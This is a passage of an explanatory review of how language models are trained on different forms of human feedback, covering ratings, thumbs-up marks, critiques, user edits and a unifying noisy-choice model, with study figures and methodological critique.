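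This small study used single sentences and 2018 translation systems, so it is weak evidence for a rule about chatbots. But it does count against the common claim that comparisons are clearly more reliable than ratings. The August 2026 preprint *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* repeats that ratings are noisier but cites no study for it.

Ratings from ordinary users may be less useful. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to train on 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale, which users of an online shop had given to translated product titles. The results were disappointing, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were too unreliable.

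### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the usual loss function for pairs of answers can't use it. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) can learn from these single ratings. It is based on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge an outcome against a reference point, and that a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them.

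KTO trains the language model directly, with no separate reward model. For each marked answer, it computes how far training has already shifted the model towards that answer:

r = log (probability the model now gives the answer / probability the starting model gave it)

The method then compares r with a reference point z, which is the average of r over the answers that the model itself would give. The value of the answer is

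- for a thumbs-up: λ_D × σ(β(r − z))
- for a thumbs-down: λ_U × σ(β(z − r))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is the weight λ minus the value. Training therefore makes approved answers likelier than the reference point and disapproved ones less likely. The two weights, λ_D for desirable and λ_U for undesirable, let developers count a thumbs-down for more, or make up for having far more marks of one kind. The number β sets how quickly the curve flattens.

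If "Six minutes" gets a thumbs-up and its probability has risen from 2% to 4%, then r is log 2, or 0.69. With z at 0.2 and both β and the weight at 1, the value is σ(0.49) = 0.62 and the loss is 0.38. The curve is steepest near the reference point, so an answer far from it on either side has little further effect. This should limit the damage from a mistaken click on an answer the model already strongly favours.

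Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one "desirable" and one "undesirable" example, which discards the information about which answers were paired. Their method, KTO, still matched or beat DPO, the standard method for pairs, on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. A simpler method, which gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, performed about as well as DPO on every model except the largest.

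These results show that training can work without paired answers. They are weaker evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because "desirable" here often meant only that someone had preferred an answer to one alternative. Ethayarajh and colleagues maintain that KTO's success doesn't depend on deriving its labels from preference data. They also conclude that no single loss function is best in every setting. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) later applied KTO to models that refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it word by word.

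### Scores for separate qualities

Rating each quality separately avoids mixing accuracy with tone and length in a single score. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a data set of such ratings that the chip company NVIDIA released, with 10,681 prompts and two answers to each. At least three raters scored every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that the scores would reflect the difference between them.

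The raters supplied far less than the 11.6 bits of information that five such scores could carry. Helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94, so the correctness scores added little information. Coherence scores averaged about 3.6 out of 4 because nearly every answer was coherent. But verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06), so it was worth recording separately.

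Raters agreed poorly at first, reaching 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence on weighted kappa, a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements are penalised more than small ones. Clearer instructions and stricter checks raised these to 0.71 and 0.39. The researchers then dropped the prompts on which raters were furthest apart, which raised helpfulness to 0.79. By the end, they and their contractor had discarded about half of all annotations, so some of the improvement came from removing disagreements rather than from raters agreeing more.

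The reward model learns to predict all five scores as numbers. Wang, Dong and colleagues give two reasons why this should work better than learning from comparisons. First, a model that predicts verbosity separately is less likely to mistake length for quality. Second, scores learned from comparisons are meaningful only between answers to the same prompt, because their zero point is arbitrary. With ratings, an annotator can record that both answers about eggs were good and both answers about tax were bad.

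HelpSteer2 tested this on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 got 88.8% right after training on HelpSteer2's data and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's much larger set of comparisons. But it got only 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which used the same five scores but had one rater per answer and answers from weaker models. The form of feedback therefore can't explain the success by itself, and better answers and more careful rating probably explain much of it. RewardBench also tests only which answer wins, so it doesn't measure whether a reward model can tell how much better one answer is.

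More recently, *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) used the scores to represent different people's tastes, which a bare choice between two answers can't do. It treats different mixtures of the five qualities as different tastes and tests how well a model can follow each one. The same scored answers can represent both a person who wants detail and one who wants brevity.

### Marks on a sentence or a reasoning step

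Marking "ten minutes" as a factual error in answer B about the egg would show the model exactly which words were wrong, unlike a lost comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues note that finer marks are much easier for a model to learn from but often tedious for people to give. One compromise is to ask raters about single steps but show them several from the same recording together, so they keep the context.

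In fine-grained RLHF, which Wu, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023, raters mark the faulty parts of an answer and say what kind of fault each one is. Separate reward models learn the different kinds of fault, and during training they score the answer piece by piece, so that penalties apply close to the faulty words. PRM800K, a data set that OpenAI released the same year, contains similarly detailed feedback on reasoning. People marked each step in machine-written solutions to maths problems as right, wrong or neutral, and a reward model learned from these labels to score steps instead of final answers.

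Step marks have to be collected in large numbers to be useful. Lightman and colleagues, who built PRM800K, found that an earlier project with similar methods had collected too little feedback to show the intended benefit, Chaudhari and colleagues report. According to the 2026 preprint, step marks improve generalisation, and for software agents a program can often supply them by checking whether each action had the right effect. The preprint also warns that researchers often judge models trained on step marks by their final answers alone, which leaves any improvement in the reasoning itself unmeasured.

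A 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, which the preprint cites, compared forms of model-generated feedback and found that none was best for every task.

### How much the binary choice tells in HelpSteer3

The preprint also tries to measure what each form adds. It uses HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's 2025 data set, in which several raters judged each pair of answers, each giving a choice, a score and written comments. The preprint describes the score as a measure of quality but uses its size to measure how strongly the rater preferred one answer. Its analysis therefore covers comparisons and their strength, not independent ratings of single answers.

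For each pair, the researchers tried to predict which answer the majority of raters chose. They estimated mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict the majority's choice from one rater's choice alone, then added that rater's score, and then the rater's written reasons, which a small language model had turned into 384 numbers. They counted each improvement in predictions on data held back from training as information supplied by the added form of feedback. They repeated this over ten different splits of the data.

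One rater's choice provided most of the information about the majority's choice, and the score and reasons added only a modest amount. The researchers conclude that plain comparisons are often enough for general training, while comments are better for targeted improvement.

The design favours the plain choice because each rater's choice counts toward the majority it is used to predict. If three raters each tossed a coin instead of reading the answers, any one of them would still match the majority 75% of the time, so that rater's choice would carry 0.19 bits of information about the majority. Scores and comments don't have this advantage. The target also records only which answer won, so information about how much better it was, or why, counts only if it helps predict the winner. Because the choice came first, any information it shared with the score was attributed to the choice. A fairer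 test would use each rater's feedback to predict the majority of the other raters.

The choice of classifier may also matter. The researchers argue that using one method throughout keeps the forms of feedback comparable, because any bias shifts every estimate in the same direction. But the shifts could differ in size, since a simple classifier probably works better with a single yes or no than with 384 numbers that summarise a paragraph.

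The written comments were more useful for predicting how strongly a rater preferred an answer. They provided 0.89 bits of information about this beyond what the choice itself revealed, and about zero when the researchers shuffled them among raters. Within single subjects, the figure ranged from 0.72 bits for code to 0.86 for general questions. However, the comments may partly restate the score, since a rater who has just marked a strong preference is likely to write "much better".

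The figures on disagreement are weaker. The text of the two answers alone predicted 10.4% of the variation in how evenly raters split. The figure was also 10.4% for multilingual questions, but it was 4.3% for science and mathematics, 1.5% for code and 0.6% for general questions. Raters disagreed more in some subjects than in others, so some of the overall figure may come from recognising a question's subject. According to the preprint's introduction, written comments explain disagreement, but the researchers left them out of this test because raters write them while making their choices, and the comments would have revealed the disagreement.

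The last measurement concerns whether comments point towards a better answer. For each rater, the researchers took the difference between the comments on the preferred and rejected answers, and the difference between the answers themselves, both represented as long lists of numbers. They then scored how closely the two differences pointed in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The average was 0.07, against zero for shuffled data, and ranged from 0.03 for multilingual questions to 0.10 for code. Values this small are normal for such long lists, and the effect is moderate by the usual statistical standard. But a comment that only describes an answer would also line up with it to some degree, even if it didn't tell the model how to improve.

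## What do written critiques add, and how are models trained on them?

A written critique can identify what is wrong with an answer, which a comparison or rating does not. However, critiques take raters about three times as long as comparisons, and most training methods can't use the text directly. The usual approach is to have a model rewrite the answer using the critique, then train on the rewritten answer.

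Chaudhari and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that writes a humorous story about two people in a particular profession. If a rater rejects the story without explanation, the objection could be to humour in general, to jokes about professions or to jokes about individuals. A model that drew the first conclusion would avoid humour altogether. If the rater writes that jokes shouldn't target particular professions, this one example rules out the other two explanations. The model still has to learn what counts as targeting a profession, but the critique leaves much less ambiguity.

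### Training on revisions

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, trained GPT-3 on comments without a reward model. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes an answer, and a person comments on it.
2. The model receives the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several revisions.
3. A scoring method picks the revision that best follows the comment.
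4. The researchers fine-tune the model (train it further) to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

For the boiled-egg question, the comment "Handy steps, but ten minutes gives a hard yolk" should lead to a revision that changes the time to six minutes. The last step leaves the comment out, so the finished model can answer the question without one.

The researchers first checked whether models could follow a comment. They asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.7%, so the researchers used only the largest models.

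The researchers then wrote 100 comments on machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. The model produced 20 revisions of each summary, and the researchers kept the one whose embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) was closest to the comment's. When GPT-3 was fine-tuned on these 100 revisions, evaluators preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% when it was fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 points.

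A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired 31 experienced raters for a larger test, reported in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. For each of 5,000 posts, a rater compared two summaries, commented on the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. About 77% of the comments were about missing content.

The researchers also changed how they picked the revision. They asked an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 whether each of five revisions had incorporated the comment, and scored the revision by

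R = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

averaged over five wordings of the question. In theory, they wanted a model that writes each possible summary with a probability proportional to exp(βR). As β grows, the best revision takes all the weight, so the training reduces to imitating that one text.

Evaluators preferred the revision this method selected to a random one only 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. Longer summaries probably left out less, and omissions were the raters' main complaint.

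The evaluators then compared each trained model's summaries with the raters' own, which were a harder standard than the Reddit users' summaries.

| Model | How often evaluators preferred its summary to the rater's |
|---|---|
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the raters' own summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions made from comments | 31.3% |
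| The same, with a reward model trained on comparisons picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The advantage of comments over the raters' own summaries, 31.3% against 28.9%, is small, and each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. The 50.8% came from a separate evaluation. The earlier success with 100 comments did not recur with the hired raters' comments, and the fine-tuned model did worse than the instruction-trained GPT-3. The researchers suspect that their own comments in 2022 had more often described what the summary should include.

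A further test separated the effect of the comment from the effect of trying again. Evaluators preferred the model's revised summary to the original 59.4% of the time when it revised without a comment, and 63.9% of the time with the comment. Picking the best of five such revisions raised this to 69.1%. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying again, but the comment also made revisions more likely to address the rater's main point. They did so 30.8% of the time without the comment and 49.6% with it, or 57.4% after picking the best of five.

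### Is a comment worth three comparisons?

Chaudhari and colleagues write that raters take only three times as long to comment as to compare, and the 2023 study they cite supports this. Its raters averaged 61.5 seconds to compare summaries, 182.5 to write a comment and 195.5 to write their own summary. But the texts were very short. The machine-written summaries averaged 29 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the comments 20. The ratio could be quite different for a page of legal advice or a computer program. Commenting was only 13 seconds faster than writing a whole summary, and it would presumably save much more time on a long answer.

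The same review also cites the 2023 study as evidence that comments work better than comparisons for summarisation, and *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* cites it for the claim that comments can be more efficient than scores. The study's results are more mixed. When the researchers used a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-trained GPT-3, the chosen summaries beat those from every model that they had only fine-tuned, including the one trained on comments.

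The comparison was uneven in both directions. Picking the best of 64 means generating 64 summaries for every post, while the fine-tuned model writes one. But each method received the same number of judgements, not the same amount of rater time. At the average speeds, 5,000 comments take about 250 hours and 5,000 comparisons about 85. The study's best result came from using both methods.

### When a model writes the critique

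Developers can also train a model to write the comments. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected people's comments on answers and their edits, and used them to train a feedback model and an edit model. To answer a question, one model drafts an answer, the feedback model comments on it, and the edit model rewrites it.

The researchers wanted to extend inference-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each answer, beyond fields such as mathematics where a program can check the result. They found that more drafts, more effective comments and more edited answers improved performance on Arena Hard, a benchmark that closely predicts how models rank in a public contest decided by users' votes. Some of that gain may come just from trying again, since GPT-3's summaries also improved when it revised them without a comment.

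Reward models can write critiques too. The model first writes an assessment of the response, for example that ten minutes is too long for a soft yolk, and then scores the response with that assessment as part of its input. This should help when finding the fault takes some reasoning.

According to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, some of these models learn by imitating critiques. In 2024, Ankner and colleagues trained one that writes a critique as part of each judgement. In 2025, Ye and colleagues generated artificial critiques because human-written ones are scarce. Other models treat scoring as a reasoning problem. Saha and colleagues trained one in 2025 to plan its evaluation of an answer before judging it. The critic in all these systems is a model, even where people wrote some of its training examples. The preprint doesn't compare the accuracy of these systems with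 that of ordinary reward models.

### Critiques in reinforcement learning

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Critique-GRPO, a method that adds critiques to reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The critiques come from either a model or a rule that checks the final answer, not from people.

The method builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which a model answers the same question several times. Each right answer gets a score of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

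When all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, Critique-GRPO gives the model those answers with critiques and has it revise them. The method adds some of the revisions to the original answers, taking correct ones first, and training treats them as answers to the question alone. Training gives extra weight to words that the model would have been unlikely to produce.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the model's average score across eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

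| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct revisions made from critiques | 35.2% |
| GRPO with right-or-wrong scores only | 41.2% |
| An improved GRPO, also with scores only | 42.7% |
| Critique-GRPO, critique states only that the solution is incorrect | 44.6% |
| Critique-GRPO, critique also gives the right final answer | 45.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique from a model | 47.1% |

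Fine-tuning on revisions, the approach closest to Scheurer and colleagues' method, did much worse here than reinforcement learning with scores alone. Critiques helped most when the model used them during reinforcement learning.

The 4.4-point gain over the improved GRPO is less solid than it looks, because the average counts every test equally and most of the gain came from two small sets of competition problems, AMC 2023 (from 40% to 62.5%) and AIME 2024 (from 13.3% to 20%). Changes on the other six tests ranged from −1.0 to +2.5 points.

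The researchers also added the method's parts one at a time. Critiques and one random revision of each failed answer raised the score by 0.6 points, choosing better revisions by 0.7, and putting extra weight on unlikely words by 3.1. The last two parts work only on revisions, so they also depend on the critiques. But the critiques' written detail accounts for at most 2.5 points, the difference between the step-by-step critique and the bare verdict.

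Detailed feedback mattered more on the hardest questions. A model already trained by reinforcement learning failed all four attempts on 29% of the training questions. When told only that its solution was wrong, it solved 7% of these questions. Adding the right final answer made no difference, but with step-by-step critiques it solved 55%.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why critiques help. If a solution has L steps with S options each, a model that learns only whether the final result is right may have to search S^L possibilities. If a critic always identifies the first wrong step, the model can fix one step at a time and search only about S × L. With 10 options and 5 steps, that is 50 possibilities instead of 100,000. Real critics are less reliable, and the researchers counted only 60% of the step-by-step critiques as valid.

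The critic doesn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques during training, 68.3% with the standard step-by-step critiques, and 63.8% with GRPO using scores only.

### Comments that nobody asked for

Users comment on answers while they chat, and developers can collect these comments for free. Hancock and colleagues (2019), cited by Chaudhari and colleagues, argue that paid raters will compare answers but real users won't, because users interact with a system by talking to it.

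Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such comments in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with 25 models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations with more than one exchange. Of the 223 left after offensive and non-English conversations were removed, 77 contained explicit feedback.

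This is the source of the claim that about 30% of chats contain feedback. That figure applies only to longer conversations, which make up about a third of the collection, so the share of all chats is probably closer to 10%.

The 101 comments in these conversations fell into five types. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 comments, asked for clarification in 24, pointed out an error and explained it in 18, and pointed out an error without explaining it in 13. Only 9 comments were positive, probably because thanking a model, unlike correcting it, can't get the user a better answer.

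To find more comments, the researchers gave Mixtral, an openly available language model, a description of the five types and asked it to copy out any feedback and name its type. A program then discarded anything that didn't appear word for word in the user's messages. On the hand-checked conversations, Mixtral picked out 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. Its precision (the share of its finds that were real) was 43%, and its recall (the share of real comments that it found) was 58%. It named the right type for only 38 of the correct passages. When the researchers left out the five types and asked for signs of satisfaction in general, Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none matched.

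The method produced about 174,000 examples from the whole collection. If its precision was similar there, over half of them weren't feedback by Don-Yehiya and colleagues' own standard, although they consider many of the errors debatable. The standard is also uncertain, because a second person who re-annotated some of the conversations agreed only moderately well on which contained feedback (Cohen's kappa of 0.65).

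They then fine-tuned three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to those of the original models 69% to 81.5% of the time. But the original models had only been pretrained, so almost any chat data might have helped. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen chats. With GPT-4 as the judge, this version beat the original 75% of the time, while the version trained on praised answers beat it 78% of the time. With two other automatic judges, the gap in favor of praised answers was 4 and 6 points.

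Most of the improvement therefore came from the chats themselves, and the praise added a little. Adding some of the complaints and training with KTO, which can learn from unpaired good and bad examples, gained another 1 to 3 points.

### What a useful comment contains

Raters can write almost anything in a comment, and researchers have mostly relied on intuition to decide what raters should write. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) draws on research on teaching instead. In that research, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) found that feedback made learners' performance worse in 38% of the cases they analysed.

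Borges and colleagues draw on a review of 15 influential models of feedback in education to conclude that helpful feedback must give the learner something to act on, produce a constructive response and suit that learner. To be usable, it should identify the goal, show how the current work falls short and suggest what to do next. The egg comment "ten minutes gives a hard yolk" implies the goal and identifies the shortfall, but the rater would have to add "use six" to suggest the next step.

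Their framework, FELT, covers four things that affect whether feedback works:

- **Feedback:** its content, who gives it and when.
- **Errors:** the mistakes that the learner made.
- **Learner:** for a language model, what it already knows and the method by which it learns from feedback.
- **Task:** its difficulty, its instructions and whether it has a fixed set of right answers.

FELT is an opinion piece, and its advice comes from studies of human students. Some of the findings may not transfer to models, which have no motivation that a harsh comment could damage.

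Experiments on models support some of the advice. Education researchers distinguish verification, which marks an answer right or wrong, from elaboration, which covers everything else a teacher adds. Critique-GRPO's step-by-step critiques add elaboration to a verdict, and they led to correct answers on about eight times as many previously failed questions as the verdict alone. The two summarisation studies also suggest that elaboration helps, if the researchers are right that the 2022 comments worked better because they described what a good summary should include. Raters in the 2023 study had to name the main shortcoming, but the researchers set no rules on how to write the comment.

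### How much of the comment reaches the model?

The main objection to collecting comments is that developers usually reduce them to something simpler before training. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists this among the mismatches in current practice, since critiques lose information when developers convert them to scores or pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment treated a reply such as "No, I wanted..." as a bad mark on the previous answer and did not train on what the user had wanted. If training will use only a score, developers could collect just the score for a third of the cost or less. The preprint's analysis of HelpSteer3 also found that comments added little to predictions of which answer most raters preferred.

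Revisions keep more of a critique than scores do, because the model learns from a whole text that should contain the fix. But 43% of the revisions that Scheurer and colleagues selected missed the rater's main point. HelpSteer3's feedback model avoids this loss because it is trained on comments to write comments.

A revision can also fix an answer without showing what was wrong with it. If a rater objects to jokes that target a profession, the model might replace the story with one about a clumsy cat. The new story removes both the profession and the two people, so training on it again leaves unclear which of them caused the problem.

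## How do models learn from corrections and demonstrations?

A correction is a person's edit of a model's answer, while a demonstration is an answer a person writes from scratch. Developers can train a model to imitate corrected answers or demonstrations. A correction also shows what the person changed, so developers can instead train the model to prefer the corrected answer to its own, or train a second model to make such edits. These methods work less well when the person fixed only part of the answer or used information the model didn't have.

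### From translators to everyday users

Learning from corrections began in machine translation. Professional translators often correct a machine's draft, which they call post-editing, and since the 2000s researchers have studied how translation systems can learn from these corrections. *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (2019) describes the basic loop. The system translates a sentence, the translator corrects it, and software updates the system on the corrected sentence before it translates the next one. The update is ordinary training, with the corrected sentence as the right answer.

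For years, studies with real translators used only phrase-based systems, an older type of translation program. Researchers tested the newer neural systems in simulations, using corrections or reference translations written beforehand. *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (2017) reports a live test in which a neural system learned while people corrected its translations.

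People who use writing assistants and coding tools now also produce corrections. When someone fixes a draft email because they need to send it, developers get the correction without paying a rater. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, argue that such edits should also be of reasonable quality, because the users are solving their own problems.

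### What developers can do with an edit

Suppose a user edits answer B about the boiled egg, changing "ten minutes" to "six minutes" and deleting "Great question!". The simplest way to use the edit is imitation, where the developer trains the model to produce the edited text from the question alone. Developers use demonstrations the same way, as in the first stage of InstructGPT. This training leaves out the original draft, so the model isn't shown that the user changed the cooking time and kept the advice about the tap.

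The second route treats the edited answer as preferred and the draft as rejected, so that DPO can train on the pair. DPO uses the same r as KTO, the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made an answer. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss is

−log σ(r_edited − r_draft)

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. Before training, both values of r are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the edited answer and halves that of the draft, the difference is 1.39, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

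Pairs made from edits differ from InstructGPT's pairs because a person wrote one of the two answers. Misra and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry formula still holds if users' edits are proportional to an ideal model's preferences. For example, if an ideal model would be three times as likely to write answer B as answer A, users must be three times as likely to turn A into B as B into A.

Developers can also train a separate model to edit, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3. The editing model sees the draft as well as the question, so it can learn what to change and what to keep. It may still edit differently from a person. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports that language models tend to scatter many edits through a text and change its meaning, while people make self-contained edits that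 preserve it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model that suggests edits sentence by sentence, each of which the writer can accept or reject. The training rewarded edits that kept the meaning, read fluently and made the argument more appropriate.

### Imitation or preference?

Misra and colleagues compared imitation with DPO on the same edits. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries and emails, and a larger language model played the user. This user had a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points" or "brief", that varied with the type of article. A thorough user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, and a partial user applied only some of the preferences each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user.

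They then tested every trained model with the thorough user on 200 requests. The table gives the number of word changes the user made, divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
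| DPO, edited text preferred to draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation helped with summaries when the training edits were thorough, but barely helped when they were partial. This fits the researchers' theory that, with more data, an imitating model gets closer to the text users wrote, including any faults they left in. DPO only needs the edited text to be better than the draft, so partial edits should harm it less.

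The last row describes a system that starts with all the trained models and increasingly uses the ones whose drafts need the fewest edits. It didn't have the best score in any column, but its largest gap from the best score was 0.159, the smallest of any method. The simpler method of training with imitation and DPO together was practically tied, at 0.161.

DPO may have done poorly on thoroughly edited summaries because models trained with it, alone or with imitation, tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and the researchers had to trim their output. The researchers also described a third use of edits, in which a model learns to predict how much a user will change and reinforcement learning then lowers the predicted amount. They analysed this method only in theory because it was hard to implement.

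### When the editor knows more than the model

A correct edit can still teach the model something harmful. If someone in the mountains changes a boiling time from six minutes to eight, they are right, because water boils at a lower temperature there. But the question didn't mention mountains, so a model that imitates the edit learns the wrong time for people at lower altitudes.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied this problem in medicine by analysing 30,000 notes that a commercial tool drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients, and that clinicians then edited. They estimated that in more than 45% of the notes, clinicians had added at least one thing that the model's input didn't support, such as a test result that nobody mentioned in the recorded conversation.

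These notes were private, so the researchers built a substitute from public hospital records. Three small language models summarised 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each summary to match the content and style of the one a clinician had written. The researchers trained each small model to imitate the edited versions of its own summaries. They measured how well the medical terms in the new summaries matched the clinicians', and checked the summaries' accuracy against the patients' earlier notes.

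| Model | Match with clinicians' terms (0 to 1) | Accuracy according to the notes (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.23 → 0.36 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.25 → 0.38 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.29 → 0.36 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

The models had learned to write more like clinicians and to include details that were unavailable to them. Training on summaries that clinicians wrote themselves had similar effects, so demonstrations carry the same risk.

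The researchers then had GPT-5.5 check every edit against the patient's notes and undo the unsupported ones. Models trained on the filtered edits still matched the clinicians better, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary more faithful to the notes than the summary from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model in nine cases.

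Ten cases is a small sample, and the filter makes mistakes. On one model's summaries, it agreed with clinicians about 78% of the time on whether the notes supported an edit. GPT-5.5 also filtered edits it had produced itself, although the main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

Corrections, demonstrations and comparisons look like quite different kinds of data, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one model for all of them. When people give feedback, they choose from a set of options and usually, though not always, pick a good one. If v is the worth of an option to the person, the chance of choosing option c is

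P(c) = exp(β × v(c)) / (sum of exp(β × v) over all the options)

β is the noise parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they choose the best option almost every time.

Suppose the answers about the egg are worth 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. At β = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the person chooses A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. At β = 3, they choose A 95% of the time. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

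The options depend on the form of feedback, and the person may never see them listed. Jeon and colleagues work with robots, so the options they consider are usually movements.

| Feedback | What the person chooses from |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot, each of which bends its path in a different way |
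| Improvement | The robot's behaviour and the person's improved version |
| Emergency stop | Stopping the robot or letting it continue |
| Reward or punishment | What the robot did and what the person expected it to do |

An edited text could count as either a correction or an improvement in this table. DPO treats it as an improvement, where the person chooses the edited text over the original. Treating it as a correction would give the model more information, because it would imply that the person also preferred this edit to every other edit they could have made.

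The developer infers what a person values from their choice. Suppose a person picks A, and the developer wants to know whether they care most about accuracy or friendliness. For someone who cares most about accuracy, the answers have the values above. For someone who cares most about friendliness, say B is worth 2, C is worth 1 and A is worth 0. At β = 1, the first person picks A 67% of the time and the second 9%, so the choice is evidence that the person cares most about accuracy, with a likelihood ratio of about 7 to 1. At β = 3, the ratio is about 400 to 1.

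Because every form of feedback gives evidence about the same values, a developer can learn from a comparison, a correction and a demonstration together by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the values are known. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that a person's choice of which form of feedback to give is informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off instead of correcting it probably thinks a small correction would not be enough.

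### Objections to the choice model

People can't consider all the options the model assumes they choose from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 words. A person who edits an answer probably considers only a few changes and stops when the result is good enough. If they correct the cooking time but leave in "Great question!", the model treats this as evidence that they like the phrase, although they may not have thought about it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that guessing an unstated set of options can go wrong, and that the sum over all options often has too many terms to compute exactly.

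The amount of noise also differs between forms of feedback. Writing a good answer is harder than choosing one, so β should be lower for demonstrations than for comparisons, but researchers have often used the same value for all forms. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested the consequences in simple navigation tasks. They asked for feedback towards a known goal, estimated β from it, and then used that estimate to infer unknown goals.

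Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. In the egg example, a developer who assumes β = 3 treats a single choice as 400-to-1 evidence, so a careless click the other way would mislead the model just as strongly. A developer who assumes β = 1 would need more choices to reach the same confidence, but could recover from a mistake.

The best form of feedback to ask for also depended on how noisy people were. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were careful, but comparisons were better when people were very noisy, even with the same β for both. A careless demonstration can be almost anything and often reveals little about the person's goal, whereas a developer can choose two options that differ in an informative way. This weakens the common rule of thumb of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, which had worked best in Jeon and colleagues'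 own experiments.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried their method with seven people. Estimating β separately for each form helped with demonstrations, made little difference to comparisons, and helped most when the system could choose which form to request. However, the researchers had deliberately made demonstrations difficult with slippery controls. The study shows that differences in noise between forms matter, but not how large those differences are when people write or compare texts.

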